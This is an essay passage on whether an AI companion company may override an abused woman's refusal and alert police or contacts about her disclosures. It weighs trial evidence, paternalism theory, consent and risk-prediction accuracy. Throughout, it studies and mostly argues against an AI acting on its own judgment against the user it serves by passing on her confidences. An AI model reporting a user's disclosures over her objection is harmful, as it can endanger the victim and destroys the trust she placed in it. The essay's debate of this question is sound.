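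Among the 113 Māori women, however, the aid lowered the violence score by 12 points, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 23. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, and the benefit appeared by six months. But they also compared women with and without children, looked at two main outcomes at three points in time, and didn't correct for the number of tests, so the finding needs a second trial before anyone relies on it. One of their explanations is that Māori women often avoid official services because of discrimination, and could use a website without fear of being judged or losing their children. If so, private online help may be most valuable to people who distrust the authorities, and an AI system that sent reports to those authorities would lose that advantage.

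In Australia, women given the simpler website did slightly better on one main outcome. *An online healthy relationship tool and safety decision aid for women* (Hegarty, Tarzia and colleagues, 2019) found that they were somewhat more confident in their ability to cope after a year than women given the tailored aid. The researchers suggest that the tailored aid, which took 30 to 60 minutes, may have been too complex, or may have raised hopes of a better relationship that weren't met. Straight after using it, 75% of women said it had made them more aware of possible problems in their relationship, compared with 57% in the control group. But after a year, the two groups were equally afraid of their partners and had almost identical abuse scores (17.1 and 17.0 out of 150). A chatbot may likewise help Dana see that the choking is abuse, which is important for her to know, without making her any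 safer.

The most direct warning for a case like Dana's comes from the Canadian trial. *Longitudinal impacts of an online safety and health intervention for women* (Ford-Gilboe, Varcoe and colleagues, 2020) compared a tailored plan drawn from 54 strategies with a fixed list of ten. Women who didn't live with the abuser did better with the tailored plan. Among the 126 who did, those given the short list did better, by 0.64 standard deviations on the measure of coercive control and 0.36 on trauma symptoms. The trial was too small to settle differences between subgroups, and the researchers didn't test this one for statistical significance. But a long plan could plausibly burden a woman who has to carry it out while her partner is watching, so an assistant should consider giving Dana five lines of advice rather than two pages.

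### Why the websites made so little difference

Women in both groups of the Australian and Canadian trials improved on most measures. Some of this improvement would probably have happened anyway, since people tend to join such studies when things are especially bad. The control groups also received real help, including an emergency plan. And everyone answered long questionnaires about the abuse, which some of the Canadian women said had made them think differently about their situation. The trials therefore show that tailoring adds little to basic information, but not how much good the basic information does, because every group received it.

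*Concerned friends of intimate partner violence survivors* reports that, compared with the usual online resources, myPlan reduced the risk of suicide and reproductive coercion (a partner's pressure or interference over pregnancy and contraception) among American college students whose partners had abused them. Perhaps younger women in newer relationships have more freedom to act on a plan, though the other trials didn't test that idea.

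The websites also seem to have been safe. The American and New Zealand trials recorded no harmful events linked to the study, and over 95% of the Canadian women said they felt comfortable and safe taking part. About a quarter found the website upsetting, but more than nine in ten would still have joined. But the trials required women to have a safe computer or an email account that nobody else could open. A woman whose partner checks her phone might well have been excluded, so these results don't show that the websites would be safe for Dana.

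### Hours of help and the man at home

The programmes that reduced violence mostly provided many hours of contact with a person. Single sessions and websites, which cost far less, mostly didn't reduce it. An AI companion falls somewhere between the two. It could easily talk to Dana for more hours than any student advocate, whereas only 17% of the women in the Australian trial went back to the tailored modules at the end of the year. But the advocates also helped women get the services they needed, and a companion that only talks may work no better than a website. None of these trials tested a conversational AI, which would also need to give sound advice.

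Help for the victim is also limited because it changes what she can do but not how the abuser behaves. Alsina, Browne and colleagues (2023), in *Interventions to Prevent Intimate Partner Violence*, combined 26 studies of prevention programmes and found that they lowered the risk of violence by about 15%, with a plausible range of 1% to 23%. Programmes that included men worked better than those for women only. This makes sense, since the man's behaviour is usually what has to change, although not all the programmes were aimed at couples in which violence had already begun.

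Unlike a website, an arrest acts on the man himself, and the English study found a much larger effect than any website has had. But an alert from an AI company may never lead to an arrest. Voluntary help has a modest effect at best on violence, though the trials found little sign that it harms women. Among hotline users whose disclosures someone had reported, about half said the report had made things much worse. The women in the trials and the hotline users are too different to compare directly, but a company that wants to override Dana's refusal would need evidence that its alerts do more good than a short safety plan and an offer of human help. No trial has provided that evidence.

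## Can it be right to override an abused adult's stated wishes?

Suppose a trial did show that alerts make users like Dana safer. Many people would still object that she is an adult and she said no. Others would reply that a woman whose partner chokes her is hardly free to say anything else. Philosophers and legal scholars have had this dispute for decades, mostly about arrest and prosecution. The case for overriding Dana's refusal rests on five premises:

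1. Dana refuses because her partner has threatened her.
2. A refusal made under threat does not express her will.
3. The harm she faces is grave.
4. Intervening would reduce that harm.
5. If someone faces grave harm and her refusal of help does not express her will, others may help her anyway.

If all five premises are true, it is permissible to intervene. People who argue this way usually leave the fifth unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it, and it is more doubtful than it looks. If the threat cancels Dana's refusal, she has given no answer, which is not the same as saying yes. Someone still has to work out what she would want, and the obvious way is to ask her.

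### Soft and hard paternalism

This is an argument for soft paternalism, which interferes only with choices that are not voluntary. Hard paternalism also interferes with voluntary choices, for the person's own good. John Stuart Mill rejected hard paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. But he allowed for stopping a man who steps onto a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, an officer may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is dangerous but not certain to collapse, Mill thought that only the man could judge whether crossing was worth the risk. The officer should then warn him and let him go, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think.

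Dana is in danger, but serious harm isn't certain. She knows about the choking, though she may not know that clinicians treat it as a warning of worse violence. Under Mill's rule, the companion should tell her this and leave the decision to her. A defender of overriding her wishes could answer that terrified people can't think properly. That is sometimes true, but a woman who has lived with a violent man for years may have thought about her situation constantly.

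In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg developed in detail a soft paternalism that permits interference with a dangerous choice if the choice is substantially involuntary, or for just long enough to find out whether it is. He also held that the graver and more permanent the harm, the more voluntary a choice must be before others have to respect it. This strengthens the case for overriding an abused adult's wishes, since a frightened and half-informed refusal of help might be voluntary enough to respect when the risk is small but not when the person could die.

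But Feinberg had in mind temporary interference, such as holding the man back while someone tells him about the bridge, and nobody can take back a message to the police. The closest equivalent in Dana's case is for the companion to ask whether anyone else can read the conversation, what she thinks would happen if the police came, and whether she knows how dangerous choking is. So soft paternalism supports asking her these uncomfortable questions well before it supports an alert.

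### What a threat does to a refusal

Carswell's review found that the first premise is true of many victims. Bailey (2010), in *Lost in Translation*, cites estimates that 60% to 80% of American victims take back their statements or refuse to testify. In England and Wales, women withdrew their support in a third of domestic abuse prosecutions, according to a 2016 figure in UKRI's *Prosecuting Domestic Abuse*. But threats may not explain all of these refusals. Bailey treats the number of refusals as a measure of how well the criminal justice system serves victims, and a woman who won't testify may have tried the courts before and found that they didn't help.

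Even when a partner's threats explain the refusal, the second premise doesn't follow. Imagine a mugger points a gun at a woman, and she hands him her purse. Nobody thinks the mugger now owns it. Then she sees a passer-by getting ready to tackle him, and she shakes her head. Her refusal of help is just as coerced as her handing over the purse, but the passer-by should still take it very seriously, because she is the one the mugger will shoot.

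A mugger may not rely on a choice his victim made under threat, but the threat doesn't entitle everyone else to ignore her choice. Similarly, Dana's partner can't claim that she consented to the choking by keeping quiet, but a company that hears about it can't conclude that her wish for silence doesn't matter. She may want silence because she understands the threat better than the company does.

Threats can affect what Dana says in other ways, some of which do make her refusal count for less. If her partner is standing behind her and dictating the message, the words are his, and the remedy is to find a safe moment to talk to her. If he has convinced her that the police will certainly take her child away, she may be refusing because of a lie, and the remedy is to give her accurate information about local law, which could change her mind. Neither case clearly requires anyone to override her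 wishes.

Many good reasons for refusing don't depend on a threat. *Killing Her Softly* (Mills, 1999) describes a woman called Laura, based on a real Californian case with some facts changed. Laura went to an emergency room with a bruised eye and a headache. She told the doctor that her husband, Thomas, had pushed her during a fight and that she had fallen into a lamp. The doctor had to call the police, who had to arrest Thomas. He spent three days in jail, missed a day's work and feared he would lose his job if convicted. His health insurance paid for the care of their daughter, who had several disabilities. Laura begged the prosecutor to drop the case, but the office had a no-drop policy and could use what she had told the doctor as evidence.

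Mills makes the example easier than a real case by telling readers that Thomas had never been violent before, which the doctor couldn't know. He had a patient with a black eye who said the worst of it was an accident, which frightened women also say. But Laura's worries about the job and the insurance would be just as sound if Thomas had threatened her every day for four years.

A victim's immigration status can also make calling the police risky. Coker (2000), in *Shifting Power for Battered Women*, lists the deportation of victims who are not citizens among the severe harms of pro-arrest policies. A woman who avoids the police for this reason may be right about the risk, even if her partner has never threatened to report her. Leigh Goodmark, a law professor who represented victims for years, writes in *Decriminalizing Domestic Violence* that some victims refuse to testify because they would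 lose their partner's help with the bills and children if the partner went to prison.

So even if Dana's refusal is coerced, anyone who wants to override it needs a reason to think she has misjudged what would happen next.

### Can someone decide freely while living with an abuser?

Another defense of the second premise is that abuse damages a victim's ability to make her own decisions, even when no particular threat is influencing what she says. Whether this is right depends on what autonomy, or self-government, requires.

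In *Autonomy Gender Politics*, Marilyn Friedman (2003) argues that people act autonomously if they act on wants and values that they have reaffirmed and can sustain despite opposition. Philosophers call this a procedural account because it concerns how people choose, not what they choose. Suppose Dana has thought it over and wants to stay with her abusive partner until her daughter finishes school. On a procedural account, that can be an autonomous decision even if most of her friends would think it a terrible one. Catriona Mackenzie notes in her review, *Autonomy, Gender, and Politics*, that Friedman requires little reflection. She also explains the main alternative, substantive accounts, which add further conditions. These might include a sense of one's own worth or the ability to question the norms one grew up with. Dana could fail such a test if she believes that a wife should put up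 with violence.

Friedman and many of her critics hold relational views of autonomy, which emphasise how other people shape a person's values and her capacity to reflect on them. Friedman thinks relationships help to cause or destroy autonomy, and she accepts that many abusive relationships control victims to a degree that is incompatible with it. Some other theorists think freedom from domination is part of autonomy itself, so nobody who is subject to another person's will is autonomous, however carefully she reflects.

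This stronger view of autonomy helps identify a real wrong, but it is a poor guide to whose decision should prevail. A woman who has secretly saved £900, found a flat and decided to tell no one until Friday isn't autonomous in the strong sense, because she still lives under her partner's control. But it would be absurd to conclude that a stranger may call the police on Wednesday. Mackenzie, who wants a more demanding account than Friedman's, allows that a low threshold may be right for a citizen's basic rights, including the right not to be treated paternalistically, while a higher one is useful for criticising oppressive relationships. We can therefore say that the woman's partner has made her less free without taking that as permission to decide for her.

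A related worry is that a victim's stated wishes may be adaptive preferences. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described how people may stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour. A victim who has given up on a life without violence might honestly say she doesn't want one. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), argues that outsiders should respond to such preferences by deliberating with the people who have them. She also warns that what looks like an adaptive preference may be a trade-off, in which someone gives up one good to protect another.

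Courts and advocates have wrongly assumed before that abused women were helpless. In the 1970s the psychologist Lenore Walker compared them to laboratory dogs that had learned that nothing they did would help. Goodmark's *Reframing Domestic Violence Law and Policy* explains that this theory of learned helplessness entered the law of several American states, although Walker's own research didn't show that victims in general felt helpless. Later researchers found women who were actively struggling against their abusers, and most experts have since abandoned the theory. A woman who is managing a dangerous man from day to day probably has reasons for what she refuses, so her refusal reveals more about her interests than the theory would suggest.

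A companion could investigate this by asking Dana what she would want if her partner couldn't hurt her and the rent was paid. If she would still want nobody to know, fear and money don't explain her refusal. If she says she would leave tomorrow, she isn't content with her life, and the companion can help her look for a way out. But her partner can still hurt her and the rent is still due, so her answer doesn't show that she is wrong to refuse an alert tonight.

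### Grave harm and uncertain help

The third premise is plausible in Dana's case because her partner has choked her. It would be much less plausible if he had only checked her phone. But an alert can also lead to grave harm, because he may attack her when he learns that she has talked. Feinberg's principle that greater dangers call for more careful choices therefore also applies to the company, which should be more certain before it takes an irreversible step that could get her killed.

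The fourth premise has the least support. Even arrest has a mixed record, including the unexplained deaths in Milwaukee, and no study has tested alerts from an AI company. Soft paternalists also have no reason to override Dana if advice she is willing to take would work as well.

The argument best withstands these doubts when someone faces immediate danger, has no time to think, and would very probably be grateful for help. But it fails as a general justification for reporting what abused adults say in confidence, because its second and fourth premises are so often false or unknown.

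### The public's interest in prosecution

Some defenders of overriding a victim's wishes appeal to the public interest rather than her own good. In *No right to choose*, Cheryl Hanna (1996) argued that prosecutors should require victims to take part in domestic violence cases when their participation is needed. If a man can end his prosecution by pressuring his partner, the state has in effect let him decide whether to enforce the law. Hanna accepted that compulsion reduces a victim's autonomy but thought the benefits to women in general justified it. David Ford, one of the researchers behind the Indianapolis experiment, took the opposite side in *Coercing Victim Participation in Domestic Violence Prosecutions* (2003), using two case studies and earlier research to argue that compelling a victim to participate may not serve her interests or needs.

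Hanna could accept all of that, because her argument concerns the interests of women as a group. But it depends on compulsion protecting the group, which research on no-drop policies has not shown. Compulsion therefore places a definite burden on individual victims for a benefit that may not exist.

Michelle Madden Dempsey (2009), in *Prosecuting Domestic Violence*, understands the public interest differently. In her view, when a victim withdraws, prosecutors should, other things being equal, act as feminists, which means giving weight to making the community less patriarchal, or less organised around men's power over women. Her earlier article, *Toward a Feminist State* (2007), defines an effective prosecution as one that makes the state itself less patriarchal. For most of American history, police and courts treated violence against wives as a private matter. When a prosecutor now takes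 such a case seriously, the state stops being complicit in the violence. A strength of this argument is that it explains why a trial could be worthwhile even if it doesn't change the man.

Madden Dempsey's position is also less hostile to victims' choices than Hanna's. She considers whether victims have a duty to take part in prosecutions, but argues against enforcing one. An obvious objection is that the state does not become less patriarchal by disregarding a woman's account of what she needs. Madden Dempsey would presumably reply that a good prosecutor has to weigh this too, which is why she adds "other things being equal". The phrase leaves a lot undecided, but a rule that allowed no exceptions would be worse.

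Bailey explains that the criminal courts could never simply adopt the victim's point of view because the law treats a crime as a wrong against the state, so the case doesn't belong to the victim. In practice, though, victims have sometimes had more control. In Philadelphia before the Civil War, according to *Against Domestic Violence*, a wife could bring a complaint to a city alderman herself. Most of the women who did so wanted to scare their husbands, not send them to prison, and the usual result was a bond to keep the peace. George Ausby, a habitual wife-beater, went to jail briefly only because he couldn't afford his $300 bond. Activists in the early battered women's movement also expected victims to decide when the criminal justice system would intervene.

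Friedman proposes dividing the work between the law and professional caregivers. The law should aim to reduce domestic violence in the whole population, so it should proceed against abusers even when a victim doesn't want to cooperate. Caregivers should support whatever decision she makes and not try to persuade her to leave. This lets Dana keep someone entirely on her side while officials pursue the public's interest.

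The proposal assumes that prosecuting without victims' agreement reduces violence, an unproven claim that Hanna's argument also depends on. Mackenzie also finds a tension between uncritical support and Friedman's belief that autonomy is valuable because it helps people to question harmful norms. A good caregiver could surely ask Dana whether she thinks the choking is normal. But the division of labour is useful here, because an AI companion is far more like a caregiver than a prosecutor. If it passes on what Dana confides, she loses the separate support that was meant to make compulsory prosecution tolerable.

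### Does intervention repeat the abuse?

Mills objects that overriding a victim's wishes through mandatory arrest, prosecution or reporting can itself be emotionally abusive, because it reproduces what the abuser does. She lists eight parallels, including rejection, degradation, isolation and close confinement. For example, a prosecutor can tell a victim that her opinions don't matter, just as her abuser did. Mills draws on the psychiatrist Judith Herman, who held that victims of trauma can't recover through interventions that take power away from them. Mills would let the victim direct the response in most cases, unless she is incompetent to decide, and give her emotional and practical help while she does so.

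Evan Stark, the sociologist who developed the idea of coercive control, answered Mills in *Reconsidering State Intervention in Domestic Violence Cases* (2006). He accepts that the state helps perpetuate the inequalities of sex, race and class from which abuse arises, but he considers the state indispensable for securing victims' safety, support and liberty. Liberty matters most for the dispute with Mills. As Goodmark summarises Stark's theory, the worst harm in domestic violence is often the loss of liberty rather than the physical violence. If that is right, refusing to intervene leaves the victim under the control of a man who decides what she wears and whom she calls, and the police may be the only people able to free her.

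Stark is right that non-intervention isn't neutral. Mills's comparison also ignores some important differences, since a court has to give reasons, follows public rules and lets go of the victim when the case ends. An abuser does none of these things. But Stark's reply supports a state that victims can use, and it is possible to want such a state without wanting one that acts over their objections. On that narrower point, Mills has the better of the argument. (In *Intimacy and Terror* (2005) she answered critics of a later book by setting out a restorative approach to domestic violence.)

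Her comparison fits some AI products uncomfortably well. A companion that records what Dana says, forms its own view of what is good for her and reports on her without asking does several things her partner does. The company may have excellent motives, but Dana could find it hard to tell its behavior from her partner's.

### Who pays for a mistake

Coker cares more about how intervention affects a woman's access to money, housing, food, transport and childcare than about how it feels. She proposes a "material resources test", under which lawmakers should prefer policies that increase these resources and should judge policies by their effects on the women in greatest need, who are usually poor women of colour. She cites the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's example of a shelter that turned away a Latina because she spoke only Spanish and couldn't follow its English support groups. The shelter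 treated her need as psychological, but she needed somewhere to stay.

The test gives a mixed result for arrest. Officers sometimes tell victims about services they would not otherwise have found. But arrest may be less likely to deter the partners of poor women of colour, and police may mistreat the couple or arrest the victim. Chicago's director of domestic violence policy and other advocates opposed mandatory arrest there because they expected it to harm people of colour, given how police treated them at the time.

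Activists who campaigned for arrest often overlooked these harms. In *Lobbying for Mandatory-Arrest Policies*, Fedders (1997) recalls that she and her fellow volunteers assumed a woman would feel relief, if not elation, when her abuser went to jail. They also hoped that arrests would express society's condemnation of domestic violence. That is a respectable aim, but the women harmed by the arrests had often not chosen to send that message.

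A defender of arrest can reply that poor women have suffered at least as much from police who did nothing. Sadusky (2020), in *The Criminal Legal System Response to Domestic Violence*, reports that advocates share this worry and ask whether a smaller role for the police would give some officers an excuse to ignore victims. Coker's recommendations meet the objection quite well. She would require police to give victims assistance and referrals, and would add emergency transport, but would let communities choose their own arrest policy. By the same test, an AI company should ask whether an alert would leave Dana with more money, a safer place to sleep or neither.

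Goodmark objects to the assumption that safety must come first. In *Autonomy Feminism* (2009), she argues that "dominance feminism", which sees society as organised around men's subordination of women, influenced mandatory policies that took decisions away from women. She says its followers treated victims as passive and powerless, so the state had to decide what would keep them safe. Goodmark prefers an "anti-essentialist" approach, which does not treat all victims as alike. Some want above all to keep the relationship, the family's income or the support of their community. She cites a study in which only 2% of abused lesbians said they would find the legal system helpful. According to The Nation's *Leigh Goodmark on “Imperfect Victims” and the Need for Abolition Feminism*, Goodmark began her career arguing for swift and harsh intervention, but her clients' experiences changed her mind.

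One reply to Goodmark is that a victim's other goals depend on her safety, since she can't keep her family together if she is killed. This reply is strong when death is likely, but adults are generally allowed to accept lower risks for the sake of other goals, as firefighters and mountaineers do. The better reply is that victims also differ in whether they want to make the decision themselves. A rule that always defers to the victim gives those who want other people to decide no way to arrange it.

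### Harm to other people

If Dana's partner is also hurting her child, intervening to protect the child isn't paternalism towards Dana. Mill's principle allows society to use force against a person to prevent harm to others, and here that person is her partner. So Dana can't veto help for her child, or a warning to a neighbour her partner plans to attack.

Dana's objections still matter when other people are in danger, because she may be the one who suffers for the alert. Suppose an alert would probably save her child from serious injury but expose her to a beating. Most people would think it justified, and many mothers would choose it. But if the alert would only slightly reduce the chance that her partner hurts a future girlfriend, it would be hard to justify exposing Dana to the same beating. She hasn't harmed the girlfriend, and it seems unfair to make her suffer for a stranger's protection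 when she is a victim of the same man.

Hanna and Friedman seem to give too much weight to the risk that an abuser will harm other people. Almost every abuser poses some risk to somebody else. If a remote risk were enough to justify overriding the victim's wishes, the exception for harm to others would cover almost every case, and those wishes would almost never count. The case for overriding them is much stronger when a specific third person faces serious harm soon and has no other means of protection.

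### Consent given in advance

Dana might also agree beforehand to a step she expects to refuse later. Philosophers often compare such arrangements to the story of Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens sing without steering his ship onto the rocks. He had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. When he begged, they followed his earlier instructions over his stated wish and pulled the ropes tighter.

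The rise in emergency calls in Californian counties with no-drop policies suggests that some victims may want to bind themselves in this way. Such an arrangement also addresses one of the worries about threats, because if Dana's partner forces her to withdraw her consent, the company can go by what she said when he wasn't there.

But Dana, unlike Ulysses, may have a good reason to change her mind. He knew that the song would destroy his judgment and that nothing he learned while hearing it could justify untying him. Between January, when Dana names her sister as a contact, and June, when she says that nobody must know, she may learn that her sister has started confiding in Dana's partner, or that he has bought a gun. She may therefore be better informed in June, even though she was calmer in January. Psychiatric patients sometimes make similar arrangements for a future crisis, and these are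 easier to defend because the patient may by then be too ill to decide. Fear alone doesn't take away Dana's capacity to decide.

Much depends on what she agreed to. If she only typed her sister's name into a settings page, as she might for a feature such as ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, she gave permission but didn't commit to keeping it in place, so a later "no" should normally cancel it. It would be different if she had said in January, "If he chokes me again, tell my sister, even if I ask you not to." She would have foreseen her refusal and told the company to disregard it.

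Even then, Dana should be able to undo the arrangement. Mill thought that a person could not validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all of it. An instruction to contact a sister gives up far less, but a woman who could never withdraw it could be stuck with a plan that had become dangerous. A delay is a reasonable compromise. Dana could cancel at any time, and the cancellation would take effect after two days, or immediately if she gave a password she had chosen for the purpose. Her partner might beat the password out of her, but the plan would still make it harder to cancel under pressure, while letting her change a choice she made six months ago.

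Dana's advance consent also has to be real when she gives it. She would need to know what would trigger the message, what it would contain and whether her sister might call the police. Accepting the terms of service doesn't meet that standard. If her partner helped her set up the phone, he may be the trusted contact.

### The state, the friend and the company

Even if somebody may override Dana's refusal, it doesn't follow that an AI company may. The state has public authority. Elected legislators made the laws that its officers enforce, courts can review what those officers do, and the officers can protect her afterwards. When Hanna and Madden Dempsey defend prosecuting without the victim's agreement, they are describing the duties of public prosecutors. A company that sends an alert doesn't make the state less patriarchal, and nobody elected it to enforce the criminal law.

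A friend has no such authority, but she has a relationship with Dana. She may know the partner, remember the last time Dana tried to leave, and have a spare room. If she calls the police against Dana's wishes, she has to face Dana the next day and may lose the friendship. She could still be wrong, but she has relevant knowledge and a reason to be careful.

The company has neither public authority nor a friend's knowledge, but it has the conversation, and it may be the only one to have heard about the choking. That gives it some reason to act, just as a stranger who hears screams through a wall should do something about them, even though he is neither a policeman nor a friend. The stranger's duty is clearest when he can help easily and is unlikely to make matters worse, and a company can rarely be confident of this. Unlike the stranger, the company is also in effect making a rule for millions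 of users, some of whom will stop confiding in their companion when they hear about it.

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, proposes that conversational AI should owe users fiduciary duties, like those of a doctor or lawyer. A fiduciary must act in the interests of someone who depends on its expertise, avoid or disclose conflicts of interest, and keep that person's confidences. No such general duty currently applies to chatbots. Erickson argues that companies take on this responsibility when they design a system to seem attentive, understanding and competent to advise. The argument fits AI companions especially well, because a company that invites Dana to treat its product as a trusted friend can't fairly claim to supply only a tool.

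Whether a duty to act in Dana's best interests favours overriding her depends on which kind of fiduciary we have in mind. Erickson's examples include parents, doctors and lawyers. A parent may overrule a small child. A surgeon who believes an operation would save a competent adult's life may argue with her as long as she will listen, but may not operate if she refuses. Dana is an adult, so the surgeon is the right model. Erickson likewise wants the AI to be an adviser that respects autonomy, not a moral authority.

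Erickson would forbid the AI to disclose information to third parties without explicit permission, except in extraordinary circumstances such as criminal investigations. That exception needs tightening. Choking is a crime in many places, so if any possible investigation were enough, almost everything Dana says about her partner would qualify. Police demanding her messages in a case they have already opened is very different from the company starting a case by sending them. The American Bar Association's model rules have a narrower exception, which lets lawyers reveal a confidence to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury.

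Erickson also suggests asking whether a harm is acute or chronic, how severe and likely it is, and whether it falls on other people. These questions are sensible, but they concern the harm the AI might prevent. A company deciding whether to report should also ask them about the harm its report might cause.

The duty of loyalty may be the most useful part of the proposal. A company might adopt a reporting rule mainly to protect itself from lawsuits, just as Brower suspects that fear of liability helps keep mandatory arrest laws in place. A loyal adviser would have to show that the rule served users. It would also have to tell Dana, before she confided anything, what might lead the company to disclose what she said and who would be told.

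## How often would an AI system be wrong, and what would its errors cost?

Before alerting anyone about Dana, a company would have to judge whether her partner is abusing her, how likely he is to seriously injure or kill her, and whether an alert would make that less likely. A competent system should recognise the choking as abuse. Predicting what he will do next is much harder, and police officers and clinicians still find it difficult after decades of trying.

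### Police checklists and the Danger Assessment

Most police forces in England and Wales use a questionnaire called DASH. The officer who responds to a domestic abuse call asks the victim 27 questions, then grades the case as standard, medium or high risk. A high grade means the officer thinks serious harm could happen at any time. Grogger, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases*, compared these grades with later violence in Greater Manchester. They counted a case as violent if, within a year, police recorded an injury or a sex offence between the same two people. This happened after 11.8% of calls.

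The grades were barely better than guesswork. Officers had given a high-risk grade to only 11% of the cases that turned violent, and 84% of the cases with that grade did not turn violent. An officer who never graded a case as high-risk would have been right more often (88% of the time instead of 82%), because most cases don't turn violent, but would have missed every victim who needed help. In some of the apparent false alarms, the extra protection that victims in high-risk cases get may have prevented violence, and others may have ended in violence that nobody reported. A victim's grade also depended on where she lived. Of 28 police forces, ten graded fewer than 10% of their cases as high-risk, while three graded more than 80% as high-risk.

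A computer program can miss fewer violent cases than police officers do with the same information. Grogger and colleagues trained a program on earlier calls and counted a missed case as about ten times as bad as a false alarm. In a test sample of about 16,000 calls, officers had missed 1,702 violent cases. The program missed 634 when it used the victims' answers, and 587 when it used two years of police records instead. Much of this improvement came from flagging far more people. The published error rates imply that the version with police records flagged about 45% of all calls, and that more than four in five of those flags were wrong. The researchers suggest using the program to decide which calls police should answer first. That is sensible when officers will visit everyone who calls, but it would make less sense for a company to report 45% of the users who mention abuse.

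The Danger Assessment, which the online safety aids use, is the best-known tool for predicting the most serious violence. The nursing researcher Jacquelyn Campbell developed it in 1985, and it asks about warning signs such as choking, guns, threats to kill and control over the woman's daily activities. Campbell, Webster and colleagues report in *Assessing Risk Factors for Intimate Partner Homicide* that 83% of the murdered women they studied scored 4 or more out of 15, but so did almost 40% of the abused women whose partners had not killed them. A lower cut-off would frighten more women unnecessarily and might restrict men's liberty unfairly, while a higher one would miss women in extreme danger.

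Roehl, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2005), in *Intimate Partner Violence Risk Assessment Validation Study*, put the Danger Assessment to a harder test by following women over time. They interviewed 1,307 abused women in New York and Los Angeles and reached 782 of them again, mostly six months to a year later. A third of those 782 had been physically assaulted again, and 8.8% said that their partner or former partner had tried to kill them. About 30% of the women in the tool's top category, "extreme danger", had been severely assaulted, compared with 3% in the lowest category. The difference is useful, although about 70% of the women in "extreme danger" were not severely assaulted.

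Some of the women escaped because they acted. In the highest-risk category, 41% had gone somewhere their abuser couldn't find them, compared with 7% in the lowest. If a warning leads a woman to save herself, it is counted as a false alarm, so these studies probably understate the tools' accuracy. But the women the researchers couldn't reach again had suffered more severe abuse at the start, and nobody knows how well the tools predicted what happened to them.

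Researchers often summarise a tool's accuracy with the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen woman who later suffered the violence in question than to a randomly chosen woman who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. The table adds three tools from a review by Garcia-Vergara, Almeda and colleagues (2022), *Risk Assessment Instruments for Intimate Partner Femicide*.

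| Method | What it tried to predict | AUC | Share of real cases it caught | Share of its warnings that came true | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH, high-risk grade | Recorded injury or sex offence | 0.52 | 11% | 16% | Grogger and colleagues |
| Danger Assessment, top category | Severe assault | 0.67 | 54% | 30% | Roehl and colleagues |
| Victim's own forecast of high risk | Severe assault | 0.61 | 54% | 25% | Roehl and colleagues |
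| Danger Assessment, later revision | Attempted killing | 0.70 | 69% | 20% | Garcia-Vergara and colleagues |
| Lethality Screen, for police | Near-fatal violence | Not given | 93% | 13% | Garcia-Vergara and colleagues |
| H-Scale, Spain | Killing | About 0.8 | 81–84% | 19% | Garcia-Vergara and colleagues |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the studies predicted different kinds of violence in different groups of women. The Lethality Screen caught almost every near-fatal case largely because it flagged almost everyone, including 79% of the women who did not suffer near-fatal violence. Spanish researchers developed the H-Scale on police cases, about one in fourteen of which were killings. Killings are a far smaller share of ordinary police cases, so a much smaller share of the H-Scale's warnings would be correct in ordinary use.

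Early results can also overstate a tool's accuracy. An updated Danger Assessment had an AUC of 0.92 when researchers compared women whose partners had killed or nearly killed them with other abused women, but the later revision scored only about 0.70, probably in part because the extreme cases in the first comparison were easier to tell apart from the rest. The worst violence may also be too rare to predict. In Manchester, the most serious assaults, such as those that cause permanent disability, made up about 1% of cases, and Grogger and colleagues considered them "essentially unforecastable".

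### What victims foresee

In the study by Roehl and colleagues, each woman also rated, from 1 to 10, how likely her partner was to hurt her seriously in the next year. These ratings predicted severe assault slightly better than three of the four formal tools, but less well than the fourth, the Danger Assessment. The University of Michigan's *Battered women are good predictors of future abuse* describes a study of 177 victims of severe abuse. Four months later, nearly all the women who had predicted no further violence had been right, as had most of those who had strongly predicted more violence. *Predicting Levels of Abuse and Reassault Among Batterer Program Participants*, a report on men in treatment programmes, concluded that women's own appraisals of risk "should be obtained and heeded".

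Yet victims can badly misjudge their danger. In the study by Roehl and colleagues, about a third of the women who suffered a severe assault had rated that risk as low. In an eleven-city study that Roehl and colleagues cite, only about half of the women whose partners killed or tried to kill them had judged their danger accurately. For the women who died, researchers had to ask friends and relatives, who may not have known how frightened the women were. Still, these women's errors are the best argument for not simply taking a victim's word that she is safe.

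Victims can be good forecasters and still fail to foresee half of the killings. In an invented example, 6,000 of 10,000 abused women feel safe from being killed, and partners kill ten of the 10,000, including five who had felt safe. Half of the murdered women were wrong, yet 5,995 of the 6,000 who felt safe were right. A company that overrode every woman who felt safe would reach those five, but it would also override the other 5,995.

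Roehl and colleagues describe two killings that support opposite conclusions about whether to defer to the victim. Galina Komar told a judge that her former boyfriend would kill her. The judge released him, and he tracked her down at work and shot her. The judge later said he couldn't have distinguished her case from hundreds of other minor assault cases that did not end in murder. He may have been right about the court file, but he had also heard her prediction. In the other case, police identified a woman as being at high risk because of repeated emergency calls and offered her counselling and safety planning, which she declined. Her husband later shot her and himself.

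People who want to override refusals fear the second case most. But we can't tell from it whether the woman thought she was safe or thought the programme couldn't help. Researchers have suggested that some women play down the danger because it lets them keep investing in the relationship and makes the distress more bearable. Others may do it to survive, when leaving is likely to provoke a deadly attack.

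Dana hasn't predicted what her partner will do, and her wish for secrecy doesn't imply a prediction. The companion would learn much more by asking her for one.

### Four models and 475 stories

An AI system also has to recognise abuse in what a user writes, often when the user doesn't call it abuse. Prama and colleagues collected 475 posts from a relationship advice forum on Reddit. They used a computer to rewrite each post in four versions, one for each combination of male or female victim and male or female partner. They asked four models, from OpenAI, xAI, Google and Meta, whether each of the 1,900 versions described intimate partner violence.

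| Model | Woman abused by man | Man abused by woman | Woman abused by woman | Man abused by man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | 16% | 12% | 15% | 17% |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 20% | 16% | 16% | 20% |
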